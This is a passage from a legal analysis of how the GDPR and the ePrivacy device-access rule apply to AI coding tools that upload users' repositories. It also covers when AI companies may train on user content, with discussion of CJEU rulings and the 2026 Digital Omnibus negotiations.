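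The EDPB expects companies to settle their roles before processing starts. A customer cannot settle roles for an upload it does not know about. It also may not know which company to hold responsible, a complaint Chengming made about ZCode's Singapore and Beijing companies. Under the GDPR, the controller would be whichever company actually decided on the uploads, or both if they decided together.

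A company can also be a controller without receiving the data. In 2018 the CJEU held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be jointly responsible for notes that its members took while preaching door to door, even if it never had access to them. Organising and encouraging the preaching was enough. On this reasoning, Z.ai could be responsible where ZCode packed a project on a developer's computer but failed to upload it.

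### An employee, a coding tool and a client file

Suppose the developer in Lyon works for an invoicing firm with a business subscription to the coding assistant. The repository includes a test file with the names, addresses and unpaid bills of 2,000 real clients. The developer asks about the rounding error, and the tool reads two files to answer. In the background, it also uploads the whole repository to the provider's storage.

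The firm is the controller for the processing that produces the answer, and the provider is its processor. If one of the two files was the client list, the firm must be able to justify sending it, which may be difficult when made-up clients would have worked just as well for testing.

The firm never asked for the background upload. If the provider wanted the repository to debug its own product, a use Musk mentioned when defending xAI's retention of data, it was pursuing its own purpose. Under Article 28(10), the provider is then the controller of the upload and needs its own legal basis for holding 2,000 people's bills.

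The provider might argue that the upload was part of the service, much as Z.ai linked its uploads to code indexing. A customer that knowingly switches on such a feature instructs the provider to copy the project. But a default setting that nobody at the customer's firm knew about is poor evidence of an instruction, and so is a clause that lets the provider use content to "improve the services".

The firm may still share responsibility. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid app, the CJEU held that an authority can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way the controller cannot reasonably be said to have agreed to. A secret upload fits that exception well.

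The provider could also argue that the firm is a joint controller. In 2019 the CJEU held that an online shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook. But the shop knew what the button did. Once the press has reported a tool's hidden uploads, a firm that keeps using it without checking will find it harder to claim that it didn't know about them. It will also struggle to show that the provider offered sufficient guarantees.

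The developer normally has no separate responsibility under the GDPR, because an employee doing assigned work acts for the employer. Using a private account complicates this, because the firm then probably has no Article 28 contract with the provider. The provider handles the content under its consumer terms and is normally a controller from the first prompt. The firm must still explain why its safeguards allowed the client list to reach that account.

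The invoicing firm is sometimes itself a processor, for instance if it keeps the records on behalf of a chain of shops. It then needs the chain's authorisation before engaging the AI provider as a further processor.

### People who never used the tool

The 2,000 clients and a former colleague whose email address is in the project's history may never have heard of the coding tool. The EDPB calls personal data "third-party data" when the controller did not obtain it from the people concerned. The GDPR protects these people as it protects users, and a developer cannot consent on their behalf by accepting the provider's terms.

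People whose data a company holds can ask the controller for access to it and, in many cases, for its erasure, but first they have to learn that the company has it. The provider may respond that it cannot find one person among millions of files. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, it can refuse on this ground only if it can show that it is unable to identify the person. A former colleague whose email address appears in a project's history, for example, can help by giving the provider that address to search for.

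The household exemption does not cover the provider either. Someone who runs Grok Build in a home folder full of family letters and photos has no GDPR duties towards the relatives whose data leave the computer. But under recital 18, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities, so xAI may be the only party with duties to the relatives. A freelance developer working on a client's project cannot rely on the exemption, even at home on a personal laptop.

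## Does an AI tool need permission to read data from a user's device?

Usually it does. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which the EU adopted in 2002 and tightened in 2009, requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device or reads information already there. It makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user explicitly requested. Lawyers often call it the cookie rule because most people encounter it through cookie banners, but it also applies to a program that opens files on a laptop.

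Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive protects a user's device as part of their private sphere, so it covers all information stored there, not only the personal data that the GDPR protects. A coding tool therefore needs consent or an exception to copy a repository from a developer's computer, even if the repository contains no personal data. The provider cannot rely on legitimate interest, because Article 5(3) does not offer that ground. If the repository does contain personal data, the provider must comply with Article 5(3) when taking the data from the device and with the GDPR in what it does with them.

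A directive works through national legislation, so a company that ignores the rule in Germany breaks section 25 of the TDDDG. In France, it breaks the equivalent law.

### Information, terminal equipment, and storage or access

*Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (EDPB, 2024), adopted in final form in October 2024, breaks the rule down into three elements.

Permission is required only if what the tool reads counts as information. Fox Rothschild's *A cookie is not just a cookie* (2023), a law firm's summary of the draft Guidelines, notes that information includes non-personal data, whether the user, the manufacturer or anyone else put it on the device. A trade secret, a database password and a computer's time-zone setting all qualify.

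Article 5(3) applies only if the information is on a user's terminal equipment, such as a laptop or phone connected to a public network. A device that only relays other people's communications is not terminal equipment. A laptop still qualifies if an employer owns it. Some coding agents work on a copy of the project that the developer already keeps with an online hosting service. Article 5(3) is harder to apply to these agents because they may read nothing from the developer's own machine.

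Finally, someone must store information on the device or access information stored there. Storage and access need not happen in the same communication or involve the same party, according to the EDPB's draft, which *Comments to the Guidelines 2/2023 on technical scope of Art. 5(3)* quotes in a reply to the public consultation.

ZCode packed ferstar's project into an archive on the device but failed to upload it. Article 5(3) applies to storing that archive even if nothing ever left the computer, so it would still apply if Z.ai said that it never gained access to the project.

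### When a program sends the data by itself

In the EDPB's view, a company gains access to information on a device when it actively takes steps to obtain it, and distributing software that later contacts a server is such a step. This counts as access even if the user installed the program and the program sent the data from the user's own machine. The company that gives the instruction to send the data need not be the one that receives it.

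On this reading, Grok Build's uploads are a straightforward case, because xAI wrote the program and a setting on xAI's server determined whether it uploaded the project.

The Guidelines also discuss local processing, where software analyses information on the device. If the software sends only the result to a server, the EDPB still treats this as gaining access to information, even though the device produced it. Cursor's design, which sends embeddings to a server, therefore needs consent or an exception, though an exception is easier to justify because the provider takes less. If the result never leaves the device, the provider gains no access, but any new file the software stores must still satisfy the rule.

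Some lawyers think the EDPB reads the rule too broadly. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) describes the EDPB's interpretation of "storage", "information" and "access" as very wide and warns of unintended consequences. A later update to the article found that the final version of the Guidelines had changed little. The Guidelines do not bind courts, so a provider could argue for a narrower reading. That argument is stronger for data that a device transmits anyway, such as an IP address, than for files that a program copies after opening a folder.

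### What counts as consent

The CJEU's leading judgment on Article 5(3) is *Planet49* (2019), case C-673/17. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery in 2013. The entry page had a pre-ticked box that allowed the company to place cookies and track the participant's browsing for advertising unless the participant unticked it. The federation of German consumer organisations sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU whether leaving the box ticked was valid consent.

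The CJEU held that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent, because consent requires active behaviour and nobody can tell whether a person who left the box ticked had agreed or had simply not noticed it. It told the German court that the same standard applies whether or not the information is personal data, since the rule protects users from hidden identifiers and similar devices that enter their equipment without their knowledge. It added that a company must tell users how long its cookies will operate and whether third parties can access them.

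A user does not consent by leaving a default setting switched on. Z.ai therefore cannot treat a user's failure to disable ZCode's default indexing as consent, and the same applies to crash reports that a tool sends unless the user opts out. Accepting general terms of service is not enough either, because consent must be specific and informed, and a user cannot agree to an upload that the terms do not describe.

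Agreeing to a permission prompt can count as valid consent, but only to what the prompt describes. Some coding tools ask at first launch whether the user trusts a folder. A developer who clicks "yes" has agreed that the tool may work with the files in that folder, but not that the provider may keep a copy of the folder and its entire history.

Under Article 5(3), consent can come from the "subscriber or user". On a work laptop, the subscriber may be the employer that pays for the internet connection, and the user is the developer. The directive does not specify whose decision prevails if they disagree. This gap matters little for a hidden upload, because neither of them has approved it.

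### Sending a file, a crash report or the entire repository

The exception for communications covers access "for the sole purpose of carrying out the transmission". It lets a program read the network settings it needs to deliver a message, but does not cover a provider that wants to read the contents of a disk. AI companies will therefore mostly rely on the exception for requested services.

The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, explained how to apply that exception in its *Opinion 4/2012 on Cookie Consent Exemption*. The user must have taken a positive step to request a service with a clearly defined scope, and the service must be unable to work without the access. The Working Party judged necessity from the user's point of view, not the provider's. If a company has several purposes for the same access, each must qualify for an exception. The opinion concerned cookies, but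 the same legal wording applies to files.

Suppose the developer in Lyon asks the coding assistant to correct the file that rounds invoice amounts. The assistant has to read the file and send the relevant code to the model, so this access is strictly necessary for the service the developer requested. The exception can also cover files the developer did not name, since the developer may not know which file causes the error. It does not cover a second copy that the provider stores for its own use, like the session archive in which Grok Build placed cereblab's planted passwords.

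Suppose the assistant then crashes and sends its maker a report with the error message, the software version and part of the computer's memory. The report may help engineers repair the program for everyone, including this developer, but the assistant can correct the invoice code without sending the report. The Working Party likewise considered website statistics useful to the operator but not strictly necessary for the visitor. The maker therefore needs consent, which it can get by showing the report after a crash and offering a button to send it. The maker might argue that an urgent security repair depends on a particular report, but this would hardly justify collecting reports on every crash.

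Sending the entire repository to correct one file fails the strict-necessity test by a wide margin. In cereblab's "OK" test, the service needed nothing from the disk. Grok Build also kept working after xAI switched off the uploads, which is strong evidence that they were not strictly necessary.

### Does indexing justify copying the whole project?

The provider's best argument is that a developer who asks for help with a large project, rather than with a single file, has requested the access needed to index it. An index lets the assistant search the project and find the relevant code, and building one requires access to every file it covers. Without that access, the assistant may miss a rounding error that originates in a file the developer has forgotten, and a model with access only to the open file may propose a change that breaks something else.

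This argument is partly convincing. If a developer switches on a feature labelled "search my whole project" and the provider explains that the index will be on its servers, the developer has explicitly requested the service. Reading the current source files is then necessary to provide it. The provider may even be able to show that an index kept on a laptop instead would be too slow.

But the exception requires strict necessity, and improving the tool's answers does not meet that test. The provider must show that the requested feature would not work without the access. This will be hard to show where rivals offer comparable help without uploading a copy of the repository, as Claude Code and Codex did in cereblab's comparison. A developer who asks for one correction has also not explicitly requested an index just because the provider turned indexing on by default.

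The argument also justifies collecting much less than Grok Build and ZCode took, since an index of the current code does not need the project's history. ZCode kept packing projects after ferstar had switched off the repository index, so its users had not requested even the feature that Z.ai later gave as the reason for packing them. A provider that needs an index could exclude the history and the password files, build as much of the index as possible on the device, and ask before uploading the rest.

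### Reading the time zone and server address to detect misuse

Claude Code's hidden marker involved far less data, but Article 5(3) covers small amounts too. The Working Party concluded in 2014 that the article applies to device fingerprinting, which combines settings such as the browser version and screen size to recognise a device.

Anthropic could point out that the program had good reasons to read both settings. It needs the server address to send requests and the time zone to tell the model today's date. Both uses fit the exceptions. But comparing the address with a list of Chinese companies and resellers serves another purpose, as does changing the date's punctuation according to the time zone. Under the Working Party's approach, an exception for one purpose does not cover another.

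Anthropic would therefore have to show that detecting misuse is itself strictly necessary for the service. Article 5(3) contains no general exception for security or fraud. The Working Party accepted some security measures that protect the user, such as counting failed login attempts on an account, but a check for resale and distillation mainly protects Anthropic's business. Claude Code also still worked after Anthropic removed the check. So the exception probably does not apply, and Anthropic would have needed consent. A reseller would have refused, but the directive still requires a company to ask when it expects a refusal.

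Anthropic has a better argument that it never gained access, because the marker may not have got past the user's own server. Under the EDPB's broad reading, Anthropic probably still gained access, because it wrote code that took information from the device and placed it in an outgoing message. A court that read the rule more narrowly might require proof that Anthropic received the marker.

The issue also affects users outside China. A developer in Lyon who worked through an employer's gateway would have triggered the same checks. The date's punctuation would normally have stayed unchanged, and anyone who knew the code could have inferred from this that the checks had found no match.

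### Who enforces Article 5(3)

Each member state chooses which authority enforces the rules on reading data from a user's device. France chose its data protection authority, the CNIL, while Sweden chose its telecoms regulator. National law also sets the penalties, so the same upload can have different consequences in different countries.

The GDPR's lead-authority system does not apply to the ePrivacy Directive's rule on reading data from devices, because it covers only enforcement of the GDPR. The EDPB confirmed this in a 2019 opinion on how the two laws interact. A national authority can therefore act without involving the lead authority when a company reads data from devices on its territory. The CNIL did this when it fined Google over cookies, and in 2022 France's highest administrative court upheld its power to do so.

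A hidden upload can therefore lead to two sets of proceedings. If an AI company has its EU headquarters in Ireland, France's CNIL can examine whether its tool was allowed to take files from laptops in France, while Ireland's DPC would lead the GDPR investigation into how the company stored those files and whether it trained on them. An authority applying the GDPR can consider the unlawful access when assessing whether the later processing was lawful and fair.

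This arrangement can bring quicker action, but only one country at a time. A French decision does not require the company to stop reading devices in Spain, and a telecoms regulator with little experience of AI tools may never open a case. A case can also start without a regulator, as *Planet49* did when a consumer federation sued.

### How the Digital Omnibus would change device access

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving much of this rule into the GDPR. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the GDPR would then govern access involving personal data where the subscriber or user is an individual. Article 5(3) would still apply to other access, such as reading source code that contains no personal data.

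The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, reproduces the Commission's new Article 88a. The article kept consent as the general rule. Besides transmitting communications and providing services the user explicitly requested, it allowed access without consent for two further purposes: measuring an online service's audience for the provider's own use, and maintaining or restoring the security of a requested service or of the user's device.

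The digital rights network EDRi objected in *The Digital Omnibus and ePrivacy* (2026) that the proposal would create overlapping regimes with an unstable boundary, since Article 5(3) would no longer apply wherever information "constitutes or leads to" the processing of personal data. With a repository, for example, a provider might not know which regime applied until it had searched the files for personal data, and by then it would already have read them. The proposal would also have brought much device access under the lead-authority system, so the CNIL could no longer have acted alone in such cases against a company headquartered in Ireland.

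The member states' governments abandoned the move during 2026. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text of 21 May deleted it. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the member state chairing the talks, recorded that many governments were concerned about changing the cookie rules without an impact assessment. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) confirms that the negotiating position the governments agreed on 21 October strikes out Article 88a.

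That position keeps the rule in Article 5(3) but expands its exceptions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, lists six purposes that would not need consent:

- transmitting a communication;
- providing an explicitly requested service, including its functions;
- measuring a service's own audience with anonymous, aggregated data;
- measuring the audience of media services, under separate conditions;
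- protecting the technical security of the service or the device;
- measuring advertising that relates only to the content on display.

The words "including its functions" would help a provider that wants to index projects, because the provider could present indexing as a function of the coding assistant. It would still have to show that the user had explicitly requested the service and that the access was necessary for it. Nothing on the list covers crash reports as such, though a report that reveals a security flaw might fall under technical security.

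Anthropic could argue that its misuse check also falls under technical security, but the argument would be weak because detecting resold accounts protects revenue more than it protects a system from attack. The June note mentioned fraud prevention as an additional exception, which would have suited Anthropic better, but Cornelißen's list does not include it separately.

Data protection authorities would supervise the rule in every member state, taking over from telecoms regulators. This change alone would not bring in the lead-authority system. A company that relies on consent would have to let users refuse with one click, and after a refusal it could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months.

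None of this is law. Cornelißen reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and it could still try to restore parts of the Commission's plan. The governments' version would give member states 24 months after the final text enters into force to change their national laws.

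## Can an AI company train on user content without consent?

An AI company can sometimes train on user content without consent, because consent is only one of the legal bases in the GDPR. In May 2025, a German court let Meta train on public Facebook and Instagram posts on the basis of legitimate interest. A company that wants to train on private chats has a weaker case, and one that copied a repository without telling its owner has hardly any.

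The ePrivacy rule on device access governs how a company takes a file from a laptop, but not everything the company later does with it. Training needs its own legal basis under the GDPR.

### Consent and contract

Consent to training must meet the standard the CJEU applied in *Planet49*, so accepting general terms of service is not enough, and neither is leaving on a training setting that the company enabled by default. Consent must also be freely given, the company must be able to prove it, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

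A provider that requires users to accept training before it answers their questions will struggle to show that they consented freely, because it can answer a question without training on it. The CJEU considered this kind of pressure in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), case C-252/21, after Germany's competition authority prohibited Meta from combining Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites without users' consent. The court held that users must be able to refuse individual data-processing operations that the contract does not require and still use the service. If necessary, the company may offer them an equivalent alternative for an appropriate fee. An AI company that trains on free chats but not on paid ones might rely on this ruling, provided that the paid version is equivalent and the price is reasonable.

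A provider with valid consent from all its users would still need another legal basis to process personal data about the clients, colleagues and relatives who appear in those users' content.

The contract basis allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. In the same judgment, the CJEU held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to what the contract promises the user. It is not enough for the processing to be useful or mentioned in the contract. A chatbot can answer a user's question without using it to train later models, as providers show when they let users switch training off.

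Training is occasionally the service itself, as when someone pays a company to build a synthetic copy of their voice by training a model on their recordings. But a shop that orders a model trained on its customers' emails cannot use its contract with the AI company to justify processing the customers' data, because the customers are not parties to that contract. Private AI companies can rarely invoke a legal obligation, a public task or someone's vital interests, so they usually have to rely on legitimate interest.

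### The three steps of legitimate interest

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 explains how authorities should apply the three conditions for legitimate interest to AI models: the interest must be lawful, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it.

Most AI companies can satisfy the first condition. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational assistant and improving fraud detection. The interest can also be purely commercial, as the CJEU confirmed in *KNLTB* (2024), case C-621/22, about a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' details to two sponsors. The Dutch data protection authority had fined the association €525,000 and argued that only an interest recognised in law could count. The court disagreed, holding that the interest need only be lawful.

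Necessity is harder to show. The company must establish that training on personal data serves its aim and that no less intrusive method would serve it as well. If it could build the model without personal data, it must do so, and if it needs some, it may use only a proportionate amount.

In *KNLTB*, the CJEU pointed out that the association could have told its members in advance and asked them for permission. Opponents of AI training can make the same point about any provider whose users have accounts. The ruling is more plausibly read as treating consent as a less intrusive alternative only where asking for it would serve the company's interest about as well. Otherwise, no company that can contact its users could rely on legitimate interest, even though the GDPR does not rank consent above the other legal bases. Whether asking would work about as well for AI training depends on how many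 users would agree and how much worse a model trained only on their data would be.

The last step is to balance the company's interest against the effects on people. The EDPB considers how sensitive the data are, how the company collected them, how many people are involved and what the model might later do, such as repeat someone's address to a stranger. It also warns that indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves.

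The answer depends largely on what people could reasonably expect when they handed over their data. Relevant factors include whether the data were public, what relationship the person had with the company and whether the person knew the data were online. If a company does not disclose that it trains on user content, it is harder to argue that people expected it to, but an accurate privacy notice does not by itself prove that they did.

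In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this interest could override users' rights when Meta collected data on such a scale and users could not reasonably expect it. The ruling concerned tracking across websites and apps, which is more intrusive than keeping conversations on one service. Still, an AI company that justifies training as "improving our services" is relying on an interest that the court has already treated with suspicion.

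A company can improve its position with safeguards that reduce the effects on people. The EDPB gives credit only for measures that go beyond what the GDPR already requires. Examples are:

- removing names and other identifiers, or replacing them with invented ones, before training;
- leaving a reasonable period between collecting the data and using them, so that people have time to object;
- letting people opt out from the start without giving a reason;
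- deleting data on request even where the law would not require it;
- informing people by email or through a media campaign as well as in a privacy notice.

The Opinion does not settle whether any given company may train on its users' data. Truth on the Market criticises it for leaving so much to the authorities that enforce the GDPR. A company can follow all the guidance and still not know how its regulator will decide.

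### The Cologne ruling on Meta's public posts

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI models on content that adult users in the EU had made public on Facebook and Instagram. It planned to start on 27 May and gave users an objection form. The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction. The court refused on 23 May (case 15 UKl 2/25).

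The judges accepted Meta's interest in developing AI and found no less intrusive alternative that would have worked equally well. They reasoned that a large model needs large amounts of data and that Meta could not fully anonymise that much material.

In balancing the interests, the court gave great weight to the fact that the posts were already public and that search engines could find them. Meta had also committed to removing direct identifiers such as full names, email addresses and phone numbers, and users had several weeks to object or make their posts private. The court acknowledged that people who had posted before Meta first announced such plans in mid-2024 could not have expected this use, but found that the other factors outweighed this.

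Posts about illness, religion or politics raised a separate problem under Article 9. For what users posted about themselves, the court relied on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. That exception does not cover a post in which someone describes a friend's illness. For such posts, the court drew on a CJEU case about search engines and held that Article 9's prohibition takes effect only when the friend asks Meta to remove the information. It considered this reading justified because Meta was not looking for sensitive data about anyone in particular.

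The privacy organisation noyb, which had also threatened to sue Meta, disputed the claim of necessity, noting that OpenAI and Mistral had built strong models without access to a social network's data. This weakens any claim that a good model needs Facebook posts, though those companies had other large sources, some of which also contained personal data. noyb also commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, in which only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. Opponents can cite this as evidence that Meta acted against its users' wishes, but it could also help Meta's case because it suggests that asking for consent would have left the company with far less data.

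The reasoning on Article 9 is the weakest part of the Cologne judgment. The rule on datasets that mix sensitive and ordinary data comes from *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, where the CJEU did not make the prohibition depend on a request from the person concerned. The CJEU's later ruling in *Russmedia* (C-492/23, 2025) makes the Cologne approach even harder to defend. Someone had placed a false advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The operator took it down soon after she complained, but the court held that operators must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. The case concerned publication rather than training, so Meta could try to distinguish it.

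The Cologne decision also has limited authority, because the court examined the facts only provisionally, as German courts do in urgent proceedings, and did not refer any question to the CJEU. In August 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application by the Dutch foundation SOMI because the matter was not urgent, so its decision does not settle whether the training was lawful.

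### Private chats that mention other people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to support a brother with depression and mentions the brother's name and medication. The provider trains on consumer chats by default.

The provider has a lawful interest, as Meta had. It can argue that real conversations reveal misunderstandings that invented ones would not. But it would have to explain why it could not remove the names first, or train only on the chats of users who had agreed.

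The balance looks quite different from the one in Cologne. Only the user and the provider had access to this conversation, and people confide in chatbots partly for that reason. Meta's plan excluded private messages between users, so neither the Cologne court nor Ireland's DPC, which reviewed the plan, approved training on them. The user might still have expected training if the provider had announced it prominently before the first chat and offered a working switch. The brother had no such chance, because he does not know that the conversation exists and cannot change a setting in someone else's account.

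A provider with a clear notice, good filters and an early opt-out has a respectable argument that legitimate interest allows it to train on everyday chats about recipes or spreadsheets. If a user mentions their brother's depression, however, that is health data. Even a company that passes the balancing test then needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, which do not include legitimate interest. The exception for data that people have made public themselves does not cover a private conversation, and the user's explicit consent could cover only the user's own health data.

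The provider might invoke the Cologne court's view that the prohibition applies only after the person concerned makes a request. But the comparison with search engines is weaker here, because a search engine links to pages that others have published, whereas the chatbot provider invited the conversation and stored it. In practice, the provider would have to filter out sensitive chats before training, and no filter catches all of them.

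### Using old conversations for a new purpose

If a provider collected conversations to answer questions and later decides to train on them, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires it to check whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, unless the person concerned consents or a law permits the change. The EDPB left this question out of Opinion 28/2024.

The provider must consider how closely the original and new purposes are connected, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards it has. Improving a chatbot has some connection with running it, but building a different product, such as a model for screening job applicants, has much less. If the provider promised a user in 2023 that it would use chats only to provide answers, that user has a strong objection to either use.

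The CJEU allowed some technical reuse of customer data in *Digi* (2022), case C-77/21. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied customer data into a separate database to run tests and correct errors. The court held that this could be compatible with the original purpose, because correcting errors helped Digi provide the service customers had ordered. An AI company could cite the case to defend looking at a failed conversation to fix a fault. Training goes further, because the data help shape a new product for everyone.

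A compatible purpose does not permit silence either. Under Article 13(3), the company must tell people about the new purpose before it starts.

### A repository taken without notice

Nobody has proved that xAI or Z.ai trained on the repositories their tools uploaded, and Z.ai denies doing so. But suppose a provider did train on the Lyon invoicing firm's project, including the file of 2,000 clients.

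Improving coding models is a lawful interest, so the provider could pass the first step. It would have difficulty with necessity, because a model does not need the clients' names, or the abandoned passwords and cached files in the project's history, to learn how to round an invoice amount. The provider could reply that the history of changes is valuable for training because it shows how developers correct their mistakes. This might justify using some code changes after removing names and email addresses, but it does not justify using the client file.

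A company can lose the argument that its data collection was necessary simply because it did not disclose the purpose. In *Mousse* (C-394/23, 2025), the French railway company SNCF Connect had required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket online. The CJEU held that the company could not treat this as necessary for a legitimate interest if it had not told customers of that interest when it collected the data. The same applies to a provider that takes a developer's data without mentioning training, however strong its commercial reasons.

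*Mousse* applies most directly to data about the developer, because the provider collects that data from the developer. The clients' data come from the firm, so Article 14 allows the provider to inform the clients later, normally within a month. For the clients, secrecy matters mainly in the balancing step, because they cannot reasonably expect a use that even the invoicing firm did not know about. The firm cannot remove the client file, and nobody can object in time. The safeguards that helped Meta in Cologne are therefore missing, and the material was never public.

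Article 6(4) allows a company to use data for a new purpose only if it collected the data lawfully for the original one. A provider that breached the ePrivacy rule when it took the files therefore cannot rely on it.

The result could change if the provider asked first. It might give the firm a clear choice about whether to contribute its current source code, and it might exclude the history and reject files that appear to contain customer records. It would then process little personal data, and the people most affected would know about it.

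### What an objection can still achieve after training

People can object to processing based on legitimate interest under Article 21, but they must give reasons relating to their own situation. For instance, someone hiding from a violent former partner might fear that a model will repeat their address. The company must then stop using the data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests. It must also draw users' attention to this right no later than its first communication with them.

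An opt-out switch usually gives users more than Article 21 requires, because they can object without giving a reason. The EDPB therefore treats an unconditional opt-out as an additional safeguard, but it works only if users are offered it early enough.

A user who objects before a training run starts can keep a conversation out of it. If the run has already finished, the company can delete the stored conversation and leave it out of the next model, but it has no obvious way to find that user's contribution among the existing model's parameters. *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (ztfr.eu, 2026) calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training.

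The company can still block the model from producing a particular name or address, which protects the person from one kind of harm but removes nothing from the model. It can also retrain the model without the data, at great expense. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods, which try to remove the influence of selected data without retraining from scratch. If the original training was unlawful, an authority can order the company to erase data even if no one has objected, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes.

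### The Commission's proposal for AI training

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed two additions to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. One of them, Article 88c, would have stated that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Companies doing so would have had to minimise the data, inform people more fully and give them an unconditional right to object. The article made an exception where other laws explicitly require consent, so it would not have excused a tool that took files from a laptop in breach of the ePrivacy rule.

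The other addition, Article 9(2)(k), was an exception for sensitive data that end up in an AI system's training data. The company would have had to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal required disproportionate effort, it would have had to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

Supporters argued that the law should settle a question the EDPB had left open. Mikolaj Barczentewicz of the International Center for Law & Economics sets out this view in Truth on the Market. He also considers accidental collection of sensitive data unavoidable when companies train on material from across the web. If Article 9 prohibits a dataset because it contains one stray diagnosis, hardly any large model can be lawful.

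ztfr.eu is less impressed by Article 88c. It argues that the article would have created no new legal basis and no presumption in favour of AI companies. They would still have had to pass the balancing test, in which the fact that most people do not expect training counts against them.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, replied in February 2026 with their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus*. They considered Article 88c unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 had already confirmed that legitimate interest was available. According to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*, the two bodies wanted the article to refer expressly to the three-step test if legislators kept it. They welcomed an exception for sensitive data, subject to conditions.

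### How the Council dropped the AI article and brought it back

In April 2026, Cyprus held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. Its compromise text removed Article 88c. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, gives the reasons. The article would have added no legal certainty, because data protection authorities had already accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI. Several governments also objected to singling out one legal basis, and to putting a rule about one technology in a law that covers all technologies. Some doubted that companies could honour an unconditional right to object once they had trained a model.

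Removing the proposed article left companies free to rely on legitimate interest under the existing law, and the governments later changed their position. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* therefore wrongly presented the removal as settling the question.

The text of 21 May put much of the Commission's wording into a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but is not binding. The recital said that AI processing "may be regarded as" serving a legitimate interest, but left out the unconditional right to object and the additional transparency. Truth on the Market complained that the text had dropped both parts of the bargain, a clear legal basis for companies and a stronger right for individuals. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) asked governments to restore Article 88c, arguing that a recital gave businesses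 too little certainty and that national authorities might interpret it in different ways.

Ireland had taken over the presidency in July. According to noyb's statement *AI* (21 September 2026), a leaked Irish proposal put the rule back into the law itself as Article 88bis, with support from Germany and other large member states. noyb said the article would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", and that this could extend to decades-old messages and to people who had never been customers of an AI company. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, called this a "digital expropriation". noyb also noted that most of the large American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. In *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026), The Brussels Times reported protests outside a reception Google hosted to mark the Irish presidency.

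Rijo reports that the governments' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but adopted a revised text two weeks later. That text contains Article 88bis. According to White, the Irish ministers who defended the package said it would reduce compliance costs and support innovation while maintaining high privacy standards.

Commentators disagree about how much the article would change. *AI* (2026), noyb's 23 October response to the vote, maintains that companies' commercial interests would generally prevail over people's rights. Cornelißen reads the article more narrowly, arguing that a company would still have to balance the interests because the article refers to the existing legal basis, which includes that balancing. Cornelißen's reading fits the structure of the GDPR better, but noyb is right that the safeguards add little, since the article mainly refers to the ordinary right to object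 and to general duties that companies already have. Companies have recovered the provision they wanted in May, but individuals' unconditional right to object has not been restored.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the whole package. Germany had supported the change for AI but wanted stronger protection for trade secrets.

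The governments also kept a narrower version of the exception for sensitive data. Companies could use it only for data that enter a training set incidentally and remain there as a residue. If they found such data, they would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, prevent the model from revealing them. The May text expressly excluded data that a company collects through prompts while its AI system is in use, so a chatbot provider could not have used the exception for the conversation about the brother's depression.

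Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the Omnibus, and Rijo reports that noyb judged that 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party would weaken privacy. Until a new law takes effect, companies must justify training under existing Articles 6 and 9.

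## What must users be told, and what must an opt-out setting do?

An AI company must tell people what it does with their personal data, whichever legal basis it relies on. Under the GDPR's fairness principle, any opt-out switch it offers must do at least what users would reasonably believe it does, although the GDPR does not require a switch for every use of data.

### What a notice must contain

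Article 12 of the GDPR covers the form of a privacy notice, which must be concise, easy to find and written in plain language. Article 13 lists what a company must tell people when it collects data from them:

- who the controller is and how to contact it;
- the purposes and legal basis of the processing, including the specific interest if the company relies on legitimate interest;
- who will receive the data, and whether the data will leave the EU;
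- how long the company will keep the data, or how it decides this;
- the person's rights, such as access, erasure, objection and complaint to an authority;
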